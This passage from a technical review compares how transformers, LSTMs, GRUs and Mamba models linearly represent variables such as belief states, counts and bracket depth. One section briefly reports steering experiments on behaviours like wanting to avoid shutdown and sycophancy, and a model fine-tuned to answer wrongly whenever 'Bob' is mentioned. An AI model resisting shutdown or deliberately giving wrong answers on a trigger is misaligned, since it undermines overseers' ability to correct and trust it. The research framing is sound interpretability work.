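Here $\sigma$ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The vector $u_t$ is the proposed new content. The reset gate $r_t$ controls how much of the old state goes into $u_t$, and the update gate $z_t$ controls how much of $u_t$ enters the new state. For example, if an entry of the old state is 0.8 and the proposed value is −1, the new value is 0.71 when $z = 0.05$ and stays at 0.8 when $z = 0$.

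The term $(1 - z_t)\odot h_{t-1}$ therefore works like a residual connection along the sequence, whose strength the network can adjust. The LSTM, another gated design, has a second state vector with a similar update. Because both designs carry old state forward partly by addition, finding linearly represented variables in a GRU or LSTM doesn't show that networks can form them without additive memory. A plain recurrent network is a cleaner test because it lacks this additive update.

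Networks with several recurrent layers can also have residual connections between layers, as the LSTMs and GRUs in Jiang's parity experiments did. A fair test has to exclude these connections too.

The output layer is another reason a direction in a recurrent network's hidden state would keep the same meaning over time. It applies the same weights to the hidden state at every step, so the state can't rotate freely between steps without spoiling the predictions. Each transformer layer has its own weights, so this constraint doesn't apply across layers.

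### Beliefs about a hidden state

Several studies of recurrent networks use an intermediate variable called a belief state. Suppose a machine has two hidden states, A and B. In state A it prints 0 with probability 0.8 and 1 with probability 0.2, and in state B the probabilities are reversed. After each symbol, it switches state with probability 0.1. An observer who sees only the symbols can't be sure which state the machine is in, but can work out the probability of each, and these probabilities are the belief state.

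Suppose the observer initially gives each state a probability of 0.5 and then sees a 0. The probability that the machine was in A when it printed the 0 is 0.8. The machine may then have switched states, so the probability that it is in A now is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$. A second 0 would raise this to 0.84, while a 1 would lower it to 0.43.

In general, write the belief as a row vector $\eta$ with one probability for each hidden state. Let $T^{(x)}$ be the matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that a machine in state $i$ prints $x$ and moves to state $j$. After the symbol $x$, the new belief is

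$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. In the example,

$$T^{(0)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.72 & 0.08 \\ 0.02 & 0.18 \end{pmatrix},$$

so the starting belief (0.5, 0.5) becomes (0.37, 0.13), and dividing by the total of 0.5 gives (0.74, 0.26).

The belief contains everything about the past that helps predict the future, but it never appears in the input or the output. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether transformers represent the belief linearly by training one on sequences from Mess3, a machine with three hidden states and three symbols. With three states, each belief is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs that can arise form a fractal pattern. An affine map from the 64 activations of the final residual stream reproduced this pattern.

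In Mess3, a network could get close to the belief just by computing the probabilities of the next symbol. That is not enough in the Random-Random-XOR process, where several of the 36 possible beliefs give the same probabilities for the next bit. The process generates two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and repeats, so a predictor has to work out where in this cycle the process is. An affine map could still recover the beliefs from the transformer's activations. Distances between the recovered beliefs closely matched those between the true beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$), and matched those between next-bit predictions much less closely ($R^2 = 0.31$). But no single layer was enough, so the map needed the residual stream at all the layers together.

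Shai and colleagues describe a transformer, built by Rick Goldstein with hand-chosen weights, that solves Random-Random-XOR perfectly without representing these beliefs linearly. So neither the task nor the architecture requires a linear representation, and the one in their own network is a product of training.

They expected to find the same codes in other architectures that have a residual stream and learn to predict future tokens. But they also cite a 2024 project by Keenan Pepper that found belief states in recurrent networks trained on the same processes.

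### The same beliefs in four architectures

In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained a transformer, an LSTM, a GRU and a plain recurrent network on each of four processes.

| Process | Different symbols | Numbers needed to specify the belief | Smallest type of model that generates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mess3 | 3 | 2 | Machine with three hidden states |
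| Bloch Walk | 4 | 2 | One quantum bit |
| FRDN | 2 | 3 | One three-level quantum system |
| Moon | 3 | 2 | Neither classical nor quantum |

No machine with a finite number of ordinary hidden states can generate any of the last three. But two or three real numbers still summarize everything in the past that matters for the future, and the update formula still applies to them. An ordinary neural network can store these numbers in its activations, so the networks themselves are not quantum.

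All the networks had four layers with 64 activations each and learned to predict the next symbol in sequences of eight. The paper's description of the recurrent networks includes no skip connections between layers. For each network, Riechers and colleagues joined the activations of all four layers into one vector of 256 numbers and fitted an affine map from it to the true belief. They measured the error as

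$$\mathrm{RMSE} = \sqrt{\sum_i p_i\,\lVert \eta_i - \hat\eta_i\rVert^2},$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of sequence $i$, $\eta_i$ is the true belief after it and $\hat\eta_i$ is the map's estimate.

For all four architectures and all four processes, the trained networks fitted the true beliefs better than untrained networks did, and better than they fitted the beliefs of an approximate model that remembers only the last three symbols. The paper plots the errors of these fits without giving their values. For the transformer and the LSTM, it also compares the angles between pairs of estimated beliefs with the angles between the true ones, on every process except FRDN. The $R^2$ was between 0.99 and 1.00, compared with between 0.36 and 0.88 for the approximate model.

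Riechers and colleagues conclude that the geometry is universal across architectures. They explain that the probability of any future sequence is a linear function of the belief, so the beliefs have a natural arrangement that depends only on the data. This makes a linear code plausible, but the hand-built transformer shows that it isn't inevitable.

For some of the processes, a good linear fit is also less surprising than it looks. In the Bloch Walk, the belief consists of two numbers, $b_x$ and $b_z$, each between −1 and 1. With the settings in the experiment, the probabilities of the first two symbols are

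$$p_0 = 0.25 + 0.069\,b_z, \qquad p_1 = 0.25 - 0.069\,b_z,$$

and $b_x$ determines the other two in the same way. The recurrent networks ended with a linear layer and a softmax, so in an accurate network, $\log(p_0/p_1)$ is an affine function of the last layer's activations. Over this narrow range of probabilities, the logarithm is within about 1% of a straight line in $b_z$. Any accurate network with this kind of output layer therefore has to represent the belief almost linearly in its last layer, whatever the rest of its architecture.

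In FRDN, the output layer doesn't require a linear code, because the belief has three numbers and the probabilities of the two possible next symbols provide only one. But one of the symbols resets the belief completely, so at most 16 beliefs occur in sequences of up to eight symbols. If a network produces similar activations for all sequences that lead to the same belief, its activations form at most 16 clusters, and an affine map from 256 numbers can usually fit that many points, however the network arranges them. The Moon process also has a symbol that resets the belief, and at most 80 beliefs occur.

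Mess3 is the most informative of the four because its next-symbol probabilities run from 0.11 to 0.77, a range over which the logarithm is clearly curved, and because thousands of different sequences contribute to the fit. The plain recurrent network's good fit on Mess3 is the study's best evidence that a network with neither gates nor residual connections can learn a linear code.

That evidence comes from a single training run. The affine map was fitted to all the layers joined together, so the fit doesn't show whether any one layer has a linear code. For the transformer and LSTM on the Bloch Walk, the paper shows the layers separately, and the later ones fitted better. Riechers and colleagues didn't edit the activations, so they can't tell whether the networks use the beliefs that the map recovers.

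### A code that uses size instead of direction

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports GRUs that don't use a linear code. The networks read up to nine tokens from a set of 30, then had to repeat them in order. Each network had a single recurrent layer, so it had no residual connections between layers. The intermediate variables are the tokens at each position, which the hidden state has to store until the network repeats them.

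A simplified example shows how the code works. Suppose there are only two tokens, A and B, which the network stores as +1 and −1. It adds the first token at full size, the second at 0.4 times that size and the third at 0.16 times. Writing $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ for the three tokens, the memory is

$$h = a_1 + 0.4\,a_2 + 0.16\,a_3.$$

| Sequence | AAA | AAB | ABA | ABB | BAA | BAB | BBA | BBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
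| Memory | 1.56 | 1.24 | 0.76 | 0.44 | −0.44 | −0.76 | −1.24 | −1.56 |

Every sequence has a different value, so the value determines the sequence. To repeat ABA, the network starts from 0.76. This is positive, so the first token is A. Subtracting 1 leaves −0.24, so the second token is B. Adding back 0.4 leaves 0.16, so the third is A. This works because each token's contribution is larger in size than all the later ones combined, which is true whenever each contribution is less than half the size of the previous one. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network peels off one token at a time.

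A linear probe can read the first token from the sign of $h$, but it can't read the second token from $h$. The second token is A when $h$ is 1.56, 1.24, −0.44 or −0.76, and B at the other four values. No threshold separates the two groups, and the best threshold is right only 75% of the time.

Adding more activations doesn't solve the problem as long as the network uses the same direction for a token at every position. If $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$ are the vectors for the three tokens, then for any probe weights $w$,

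$$w \cdot h = w\cdot e_1 + 0.4\,w\cdot e_2 + 0.16\,w\cdot e_3.$$

Any direction that responds to a token in second position responds 2.5 times as strongly to the same token in first position. A linear code would need a different direction for each combination of token and position.

The memory in this example is a running sum, like a residual stream. Csordás and colleagues built a small network that works this way, with fixed sizes and learned token vectors, and it learned the task perfectly in all five training runs. A trained network with additive memory can therefore use a nonlinear code, although here the researchers chose the sizes rather than having the network learn them.

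To find out which code the ordinary GRUs had learned, they edited the hidden state. For a linear code, they searched for a rotation of the hidden state that gives each position its own set of coordinates. They then copied some positions' coordinates from one sequence to another and checked whether the network repeated the correct mixture. They also tried this with coordinates for pairs of neighbouring tokens. For the onion code, they replaced the token at position $j$ by adding

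$$s_j \odot (e_{\mathrm{new}} - e_{\mathrm{old}}),$$

where the size $s_j$ depends on the position. In the simplified example, changing the second token of AAA to B adds $0.4 \times (-2) = -0.8$, which turns 1.56 into 0.76, the value for ABA.

The table shows the results for different numbers of hidden units, averaged over five runs. All figures are percentages.

| | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
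|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | 95 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Linear edit, single positions | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Linear edit, neighbouring pairs | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Onion edit | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |
| Linear probe | 1 | 1 | 31 | 89 | 97 | 99 |

In the networks with 48 and 64 units, only the onion edit worked. The change to linear codes in larger networks is gradual, although Csordás and colleagues describe the networks with 128 or more units as having them. At 128 units, linear edits worked only for pairs, and only about half the time. Single positions had their own reliable subspaces only in networks with 512 or more units.

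The update gates show how the two codes arise. In a 64-unit network, all the gates closed gradually as the sequence went on, so each new token was added to the hidden state with a smaller magnitude. In a 1,024-unit network, different gates closed sharply at different times, so separate groups of units stored the tokens at different positions.

The onion edit also worked on large networks that had a linear code, so its success alone doesn't rule one out. The case for a nonlinear code in the small networks also depends on the failure of the linear edits and probes.

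Standard nonlinear probes failed too. In the 64-unit networks, an MLP probe that predicted the whole sequence at once was only 4% accurate, while a probe that decoded and removed one token at a time reached 97%. Someone who tried only linear and MLP probes would have concluded that the hidden state doesn't contain the sequence. A general-purpose nonlinear probe may not learn the kind of decoding required.

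Limited width partly explains why a small network learns the onion code, which needs only 30 distinguishable directions, whereas a linear code needs nearly 300 combinations of token and position to be distinguishable by direction. Feedback also plays a part. While repeating a sequence, the networks received their own previous output as input, which indicates what to subtract next. When Csordás and colleagues trained 64-unit GRUs without this feedback, the networks still learned the task, the linear probe's accuracy rose from 1% to 89%, and linear edits of pairs worked 95% of the time.

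A 64-unit GRU is therefore large enough for a mostly linear code, but doesn't learn one when the onion code, which has nested shells, is available. The recurrent update is the same in both cases, so neither the gates nor the lack of residual connections between layers determines which code it learns. Lee and colleagues list the onion code as evidence against the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, but the larger GRUs represent the same variables linearly.

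The onion code suits this task because the network needs the tokens in a fixed order. It would be much less useful for a variable like an Othello board, where the network may need any square at any time. Csordás and colleagues suspect that similar codes could appear in transformers and state-space models, but they didn't test this.

### Running counts in recurrent networks and transformers

Researchers have also trained recurrent networks to track grid positions and do modular addition, but a running count is simpler to analyse. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained GRUs, LSTMs and transformers to read 1 to 20 tokens followed by a trigger token, then produce as many response tokens as came before the trigger and stop. The recurrent networks each had one 128-unit recurrent layer, followed by an MLP that made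 the prediction. They had no residual connections between layers, but their gates still gave them partly additive memory.

A network can solve the task with a single count that goes up during the first phase and down during the second, plus a flag for the current phase. To test whether the networks do this, Grant and colleagues searched for a part of the hidden state that acts as the count, and copied it from a run on one sequence into a run on another. Suppose the first run has read three tokens and the second has read five. If the copied part is the count, the second run should behave as if it had read three. They scored a trial as correct only if the network then got every response token right and stopped in the right place.

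The task had three versions. The first used three kinds of token for the quantity to be counted, the second used one kind, and the third used the same token for counting and responding. The table shows how often copying the count worked. "Perpendicular" means the method assumed the count's directions are at right angles to everything else in the hidden state, while "any linear" means it allowed other angles.

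| Network and method | Three kinds | One kind | Same token for both phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, perpendicular | 94.6% | 90.8% | 37.0% |
| GRU, any linear | 99.1% | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| LSTM, perpendicular | 99.3% | 98.9% | 95.8% |
| LSTM, any linear | 99.3% | 99.2% | 99.2% |

The toy network from the first section shows why the perpendicular method can fail. If events move the activations along (2, 1) and an alarm moves them along (1, 1), the two directions aren't perpendicular, so copying the activations' component along (2, 1) also copies part of the alarm's effect. The count is still linearly readable, but the method can't change only the count. Perpendicular copying worked better in wider GRUs, perhaps because they have room for more perpendicular directions.

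These results don't quite establish a linear representation, because the copied part had up to 64 dimensions, and the count could follow a curve within them. Copying a single direction gives stronger evidence. In the version with three kinds of token, this still worked 94% of the time in the GRUs and 92% in the LSTMs. In a small LSTM with 20 units, the value along one such direction changed in roughly equal steps as the network counted up and back down, as expected if the count is encoded affinely.

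The count wasn't stored in individual units, though. Two of the small LSTM's 20 units closely tracked it, but copying both units' values changed the behaviour correctly only 40% of the time.

The more flexible method is a less reliable guide to how the network solves the task. It also worked at least 92% of the time for a different program, which keeps separate counts for the two phases and stops when they match. The first program's single count is the difference between these two counts, so a flexible map can make a network appear to follow either program. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports a related problem, in which edits based on a learned linear map were sometimes correct more often than the network itself. This suggests that the map had partly learned to do the task.

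The transformers solved the task differently. Grant and colleagues tried to copy the count in the residual stream after the first of the transformers' two layers, but this worked only 11% to 13% of the time. They then replaced the entire vector at one position with a vector from a different sequence. In one type of transformer, the later predictions still matched the original sequence 96% of the time, so that transformer wasn't carrying a count from one position to the next.

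The transformer was recomputing the answer from the input at every step. Suppose attention gives equal weight to all earlier tokens, and each counted token contributes +1 and each response −1. After three counted tokens and two responses, the average is $(3 - 2)/5 = 0.2$, so the network continues. After the third response, the average is 0, so it stops. In every trial with a one-layer transformer trained on a simpler version of the task, adding one more token's contribution to this average changed where the network stopped exactly as predicted.

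For a transformer to carry a count from token to token, attention at each position would have to read the updated count from the previous position, and each such step needs another layer. A two-layer transformer therefore can't carry a count through 20 steps this way, whereas a recurrent network can update its hidden state at every token.

The failed edits show that a residual stream doesn't guarantee a running count that the network carries forward. The GRUs and LSTMs learned such a count without residual connections between layers. The transformers may still represent the count linearly, because each position has to compute whether to stop, and a linear probe might be able to read the count there even though later positions don't use it.

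## Is attention needed, or can another way of mixing tokens do its work?

The LSTMs and GRUs in the last section learned to represent running counts linearly without attention, so attention isn't necessary for linear representation. It may still affect where in a network a variable becomes linearly readable, and how much of the activations' variation comes from it. Testing this requires comparing networks with and without attention that learn the same task equally well. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) makes this comparison on a task simple enough to show how attention computes the variable.

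### Finding a position by averaging moves

A walker starts at the origin of a grid and takes 20 steps, each to the left, right, up or down. In the basic version of the task, the walker must end at the origin, and every path that does so is equally likely. The network reads the first few moves and predicts the next one, in sequences of up to eight moves. A second version has two possible endpoints, one four steps to the left of the origin and the other four steps to the right, and a third adds obstacles.

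The intermediate variables are the walker's position $(x, y)$ and the number of steps taken, $t$. Together they contain everything about the past that affects the future. In the basic version, with $\tau = 20 - t$ steps left, let $\mu = -(x+y)/\tau$ and $\nu = -(x-y)/\tau$. Then the next move has probabilities

$$p_{\mathrm{right}} = \tfrac14(1+\mu)(1+\nu), \qquad p_{\mathrm{left}} = \tfrac14(1-\mu)(1-\nu),$$

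$$p_{\mathrm{up}} = \tfrac14(1+\mu)(1-\nu), \qquad p_{\mathrm{down}} = \tfrac14(1-\mu)(1+\nu).$$

Suppose the first four moves are right, right, up, up. The walker is at (2, 2) with 16 steps left, so $\mu = -0.25$ and $\nu = 0$. The next move is left or down with probability 0.31 each, and right or up with probability 0.19 each.

The researchers trained 36 small transformers, with one or two layers, and found that the first attention layer finds the position by averaging. An attention head gives nearly equal weight to every move so far. What it copies from each token is the sum of a vector for the move and a vector for the token's place in the sequence. The vectors for left and right point in opposite directions, and so do those for up and down. In suitable coordinates, right is (1, 0) and up is (0, 1), so the head's average of the four move vectors is

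$$\tfrac14\big[(1,0)+(1,0)+(0,1)+(0,1)\big] = (0.5,\ 0.5) = \tfrac14(2,\ 2).$$

This average is the position divided by the number of steps. It is the same for any order of the moves, and the order is irrelevant to the prediction.

The average alone isn't enough, because a walker that has gone right and then up also has an average of (0.5, 0.5). It is at (1, 1) with 18 steps left, and its probability of going left is 0.28 instead of 0.31. The other half of the head's output distinguishes the two walkers. It is the average of the place vectors, which depends only on $t$ and roughly follows $\log t$. The attention layer therefore gives the network the coordinates $x/t$, $y/t$ and $\log t$.

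As with Othello discs, the choice of variable to probe matters. The position $x$ is the product of $x/t$ and $t$, and an affine function can't multiply two coordinates. If the activations contained only these three coordinates, a linear probe could read $x/t$ perfectly but not $x$.

### How much of the activations the coordinates explain

The researchers fitted linear maps in both directions between the activations and the three coordinates. The map from activations to coordinates is an ordinary linear probe. The map from coordinates to activations tests how much of the activations' variance the coordinates explain. For this second map, the researchers averaged the activations over all paths to the same position at the same step, so the result excludes any remaining variation due to the order of moves. Immediately after the first attention layer, the probe could read the three coordinates,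 and they explained between 0.86 and 0.99 of the variance in the averaged activations, which had dozens of dimensions.

They also compared networks trained on different versions of the task, using a similarity score called linear CKA. If $X$ and $Y$ hold two networks' centred activations for the same positions and steps, the score is

$$\frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert},$$

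where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It is 1 when a rotation and a uniform rescaling turn one set of activations into the other. After attention, networks trained on different versions scored 0.95 to 0.97, about as high as networks trained on the same version. The exception was the one-layer network for the obstacle version, whose scores were lower but still at least 0.72. This similarity makes sense, because the average of the moves doesn't depend on where the walker has to end up.

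The MLP layer then makes the networks differ. The similarity between the basic version and the one-layer obstacle network fell from 0.82 before the MLP layer to 0.43 after it. The linear fit between coordinates and activations also got worse. On held-out positions, its $R^2$ was at least 0.84 in all 36 transformers after attention, but at most 0.86 after the MLP layer, and as low as 0.08 in one obstacle network. The paper describes this score in one place as recovering the coordinates from the activations and in another as recovering the activations from the coordinates, so the drop may mean only that the MLP layer added other variation to the residual stream, not that the coordinates became unreadable.

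The obstacle version helps explain where the linear code comes from. Its obstacles are one and three steps to either side of the origin, so a walker at (−2, 0), (0, 0) or (2, 0) can only go up or down, with the same probabilities at all three. The output layer doesn't have to distinguish these positions, but their coordinates after attention still differ. In some of the belief-state experiments, an accurate output layer was enough to force a nearly linear code in the last layer. Here the code seems to come from how attention adds up the moves.

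### The same task in recurrent networks

The researchers then trained 60 LSTMs and GRUs on the same three versions, with one or two layers and 16 to 256 units per layer. Half had only one recurrent layer, so residual connections between layers can't explain their results. All 60 came within 0.3% of the lowest possible loss, and those with at least 64 units per layer came within 0.04%. The transformers came within 0.015%.

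In all but the narrowest networks, linear probes could read the three coordinates from the hidden state almost perfectly. But the coordinates explained only 0.48 to 0.79 of the hidden state's variance. The recurrent networks' activations were very similar to each other, across LSTMs and GRUs of all sizes. Their similarity to the transformers' activations was only about 0.5 to 0.7 on the first two versions of the task, and lower with obstacles.

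A probe can read a variable perfectly even if the variable explains very little of the variance. Suppose a hidden state is $h = (a, 3n)$, where $a$ and $n$ are unrelated and have the same variance. A probe reads $a$ from the first coordinate without error, yet $a$ explains only $1/(1+9)$, or 10%, of the total variance. Linear representation, as defined in the first section, requires only that the variable be readable, so the recurrent networks represent the coordinates linearly, as the transformers do. However, methods that look for the directions with the most variance, or that compare distances between activations, could miss a variable that a probe reads easily.

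The study concludes that this difference depends on architecture. A recurrent network could in principle hold the same coordinates, because it can update an average one move at a time. If $m_t$ is the average after $t$ moves and $\Delta_t$ is the latest move, then

$$m_t = \Big(1 - \frac1t\Big)m_{t-1} + \frac1t\,\Delta_t.$$

For the moves right, right, up, up, the running average is (1, 0), (1, 0), (0.67, 0.33) and (0.5, 0.5). A GRU's update has the same form when its update gate is $1/t$. So the recurrent networks represent the moves differently because of how they are trained, not because their architecture can't express this average.

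The comparison may also favour the transformers, because the coordinates $x/t$ and $y/t$ were chosen based on how attention works. A recurrent network might more naturally track the position itself. But if a hidden state contained exactly $x$ and $y$, then $x/t$ and $y/t$ would still explain about 90% of its variance, counting every reachable position equally over the first seven moves. The choice of coordinates therefore probably explains only part of the recurrent networks' lower figures.

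Where the activations are measured also matters. In a one-layer recurrent network, the hidden state feeds the output layer directly, so it has to contain the information for the next prediction as well as the position. The transformer was measured before its MLP layer had prepared the prediction. This does not seem to be the whole explanation, because the first layer of a two-layer recurrent network should then look more like the transformer after attention, and the researchers found that its activations had nearly the same shape as the second layer's.

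The evidence is also limited because the researchers trained only one network per configuration and didn't edit the activations to test whether the networks use the coordinates.

### State-space models layer by layer

State-space models offer a different comparison, because they usually replace attention but keep the residual stream. In each block of Mamba, a recurrent state $s_t$ carries information from token to token:

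$$s_t = A_t s_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t s_t + D_t x_t.$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at token $t$. The block processes $y_t$ further and adds the result to the residual stream. $A_t$ controls how much of the old state is kept, and $B_t$ controls what the current token adds. In Mamba both depend on the current token, but once they are fixed, the update is linear, just as attention is once its weights are fixed. The state can easily hold a running count. For example, if $A_t = 1$ and $B_t x_t$ is +1 for an opening bracket and −1 for a closing one, the state is the current nesting depth.

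Replacing a transformer with Mamba changes more than attention. A Mamba block also mixes neighbouring tokens with a short convolution, and it has no separate MLP layer.

Jiang used linear probes to measure how readable three variables were after each layer of four-layer networks. The table shows averages over four seeds, where 0 means the probe does no better than chance and 1 means it is always right.

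| Variable | Network | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Transformer | 0.106 | 0.394 | 0.659 | 0.999 |
| Parity | Mamba | 0.107 | 0.211 | 0.454 | 0.997 |
| Parity | LSTM | 0.100 | 0.140 | 0.203 | 1.000 |
| Permutation | Transformer | 0.181 | 0.285 | 0.455 | 0.913 |
| Permutation | Mamba | 0.166 | 0.303 | 0.555 | 0.996 |
| Permutation | LSTM | 0.139 | 0.192 | 0.263 | 1.000 |
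| Bracket depth | Transformer | 0.993 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Bracket depth | Mamba | 0.811 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Bracket depth | LSTM | 0.732 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Parity becomes readable gradually across the transformer's layers, but mostly in the last layer of Mamba and the LSTM. Bracket depth is almost perfectly readable from the transformer's first layer, while Mamba and the LSTM need a second layer. Jiang groups the permutation task with parity, but on the permutation task readability changes across layers in nearly the same way in Mamba and the transformer. The difference between models on parity is also uncertain, because the transformer's third-layer score ranged from 0.27 to 0.95 across seeds.

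Averaging can explain the transformer's early success with bracket depth. Depth is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones, so if each opening bracket counts as +1 and each closing one as −1, depth is their average multiplied by the number of tokens. All four attention heads in the transformer's first layer spread their weight almost evenly over earlier tokens, with somewhat more on recent ones. The first MLP layer then only has to convert the average into a depth.

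Parity is harder to get from an average because it switches with every additional 1, so the network needs nonlinear steps to turn the average into an answer. Parity isn't easy for Mamba either. A recurrent state could track it by changing sign at every 1, but the standard Mamba update multiplies the old state by an $A_t$ that is always positive, and changing sign requires a negative one. Jiang cites a result by Grazzi and colleagues that linear recurrent networks with this restriction can't solve parity in general. This may be why Mamba needs several layers to make parity readable even in 40-bit strings.

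The contrast appears in larger models too. After fine-tuning, parity became readable in the late layers of a 24-layer Mamba, while in the 12-layer transformer Pythia it became steadily more readable layer by layer. Bracket depth was readable within Pythia's first few layers but emerged gradually in Mamba. In Jiang's probes for bracket depth in real Python code, accuracy came within one point of its best 55% of the way through Pythia's layers and 83% of the way through Mamba's.

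These profiles also depend on what the network is trained to predict. In Jiang's small Mamba networks, as in the transformers described earlier, bracket type was readable only if the network had been trained to predict it. At the third layer, a probe for bracket type was 80% accurate on Mamba networks trained to predict it and 50% accurate on those trained to predict depth. For Mamba and the transformer, changing the target affected whether a variable was readable at all, while replacing attention mainly affected how early it became readable.

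### Intermediate concepts in Mamba's recurrent state

All these profiles come from the residual stream, but a state-space model can also store variables in its recurrent state. A transformer can access the vectors of all earlier tokens, whereas Mamba has to compress information about them into a fixed-size state. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) notes that it is an open question whether this difference changes which concepts a model learns.

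Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, looked for intermediate concepts in both the residual stream and the recurrent state. In one prompt, they asked what the US state containing the Space Needle shares its northern border with. The answer is Canada, and a natural intermediate step is Seattle, which the prompt never mentions.

The Jacobian lens estimates how a small change in the activations at one block affects the final residual stream, averaged over 1,000 pieces of text. The result is a matrix for the residual stream at each block and another for the recurrent state. Multiplying the activations by the corresponding matrix and applying the model's output layer gives a ranking of words. Since the matrix is the same for every input, each word corresponds to a fixed direction. The lens therefore tests for a linear code without training a probe on examples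 of the concept.

In Mamba-2, a version of Mamba, Seattle was readable in both the residual stream and the state at the end of "Needle". At block 28, the state lens kept ranking Seattle first up to the last token of the prompt. In the residual stream, Seattle dropped out of the top 100 at every block during the words "its northern border", then returned to first place in a later block at the last token. The reverse happened in a question about the month whose birthstone is emerald, where "May" became readable in the residual stream near the end of the prompt but never entered the state lens's top 100.

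The table compares Mamba-2 with Pythia, each with about 2.8 billion parameters, on six kinds of task. The score is based on the best rank the correct intermediate concept reaches at any block. It is 1 if the concept always ranks first and 0 if it never reaches the top 100.

| Task | Mamba-2, residual stream | Mamba-2, state | Mamba-2, both | Pythia, residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step questions | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 | 0.470 |
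| Multilingual | 0.362 | 0.615 | 0.647 | 0.324 |
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 | 0.736 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 | 0.063 |
| Association | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 | 0.008 |
| Typo correction | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 | 0.377 |

Mamba-2's state scored higher than its residual stream on every task. Taking the best rank over 63 blocks gives each concept many chances to score well by luck, but when Wang and Reid shuffled the state's coordinates before applying the lens, no score exceeded 0.17. The state also scored higher on five of the six tasks in Mamba-1, and on four or five in two versions of Mamba-3.

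Of these tasks, order of operations is the most like an ordinary computation with intermediate results. Pythia's residual stream scored 0.736 on it, much closer to the score of Mamba-2's state than to that of Mamba-2's residual stream. Some intermediate results that can be read from a transformer's residual stream may therefore be in Mamba's recurrent state. But the two models differ in more than attention, and Wang and Reid warn against attributing differences between models to architecture.

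Mamba's state also keeps earlier words readable. Near the end of an 80-word list, an average of 7.5 earlier words appeared among the lens's top five candidates in at least one block of Mamba-1's state, compared with 6.7 for Mamba-2's state and 2.1 for Pythia's residual stream. Pythia's attention can retrieve a word from its original position without copying it into the current token's vector, so the lower count doesn't show that Pythia retains less. A fair comparison would also apply the lens to Pythia's vectors at earlier positions.

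Linear probes don't always succeed on Mamba's state. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports that probes trained on the raw final state of a 130-million-parameter Mamba predicted only the most common label. The model's representations of unrelated sentences were also almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9999. These results don't rule out a linear code in the state, because nearly parallel vectors can still be linearly separable. For example, the vectors (100, 0.1) and (100, −0.1) have a cosine similarity of 0.999998, but the sign of the second coordinate separates them. A probe can miss such a small difference if its training penalizes large weights and the activations aren't rescaled first.

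### Steering state-space models

Editing a variable is a stronger test than reading it, and researchers first tried this on state-space models with a method developed for transformers. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) studied Mamba and RWKV, another recurrent language model with residual connections. They averaged the activations for answers that showed a behaviour, such as wanting to avoid being shut down, and subtracted the average for answers that didn't. Adding this difference to the residual stream changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model, compared with at most 0.2 in a transformer of similar size with the same pretraining data. Some behaviours, such as sycophancy, hardly changed in either model.

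Paulo and colleagues also steered the recurrent state directly. This worked, but steering the state and the residual stream together had less effect than the sum of steering each separately. One likely reason is that editing the residual stream already changes the state.

Their linear probes provide clearer evidence of a linear variable. They fine-tuned Mamba to answer questions wrongly whenever the prompt mentioned Bob, and trained probes to predict the correct answer, using only prompts that mentioned Alice. On harder questions that mentioned Bob, the probes still ranked a true case above a false one more than 70% of the time. A linear probe could therefore read the correct answer from Mamba's residual stream even when the model's output was wrong, as in a similar transformer.

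In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) use "steering" in a different sense. They multiplied selected activations in one layer of Mamba by 2 or 5, and report an average improvement of 8.27% over seven models and six benchmarks. But they amplified 590 of the layer's 768 channels without adding a direction for any particular concept, so the improvement is little evidence about linear variables. It is also hard to reconcile the reported 17.5% gain on an instruction-following benchmark with a separate test on the same benchmark, where the chosen edit only matched the unedited model's accuracy.

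Wang and Reid edited specific concepts. If $a$ and $b$ are the lens directions for the old and new concepts, scaled to length one, their method replaces the activations $h$ with

$$h' = h + |h\cdot a|\,(b - a).$$

In one test, the model names a member of a category, such as a country, and the edit is meant to change its answer, for example from Canada to Brazil. The edit succeeds if the new answer moves from outside the model's top ten into its top five. The table shows how often the edit succeeded. Nemotron is a hybrid of Mamba-2 and attention layers.

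| Model | Residual stream only | State only | Both | State, random directions (best of three runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 93.5% | 65.0% | 95.5% | 0% |
| Mamba-2 | 86.9% | 77.0% | 99.4% | 0% |
| Mamba-3 | 97.9% | 90.9% | 93.0% | 1.4% |
| Nemotron | 97.4% | 78.7% | 100% | 2.7% |

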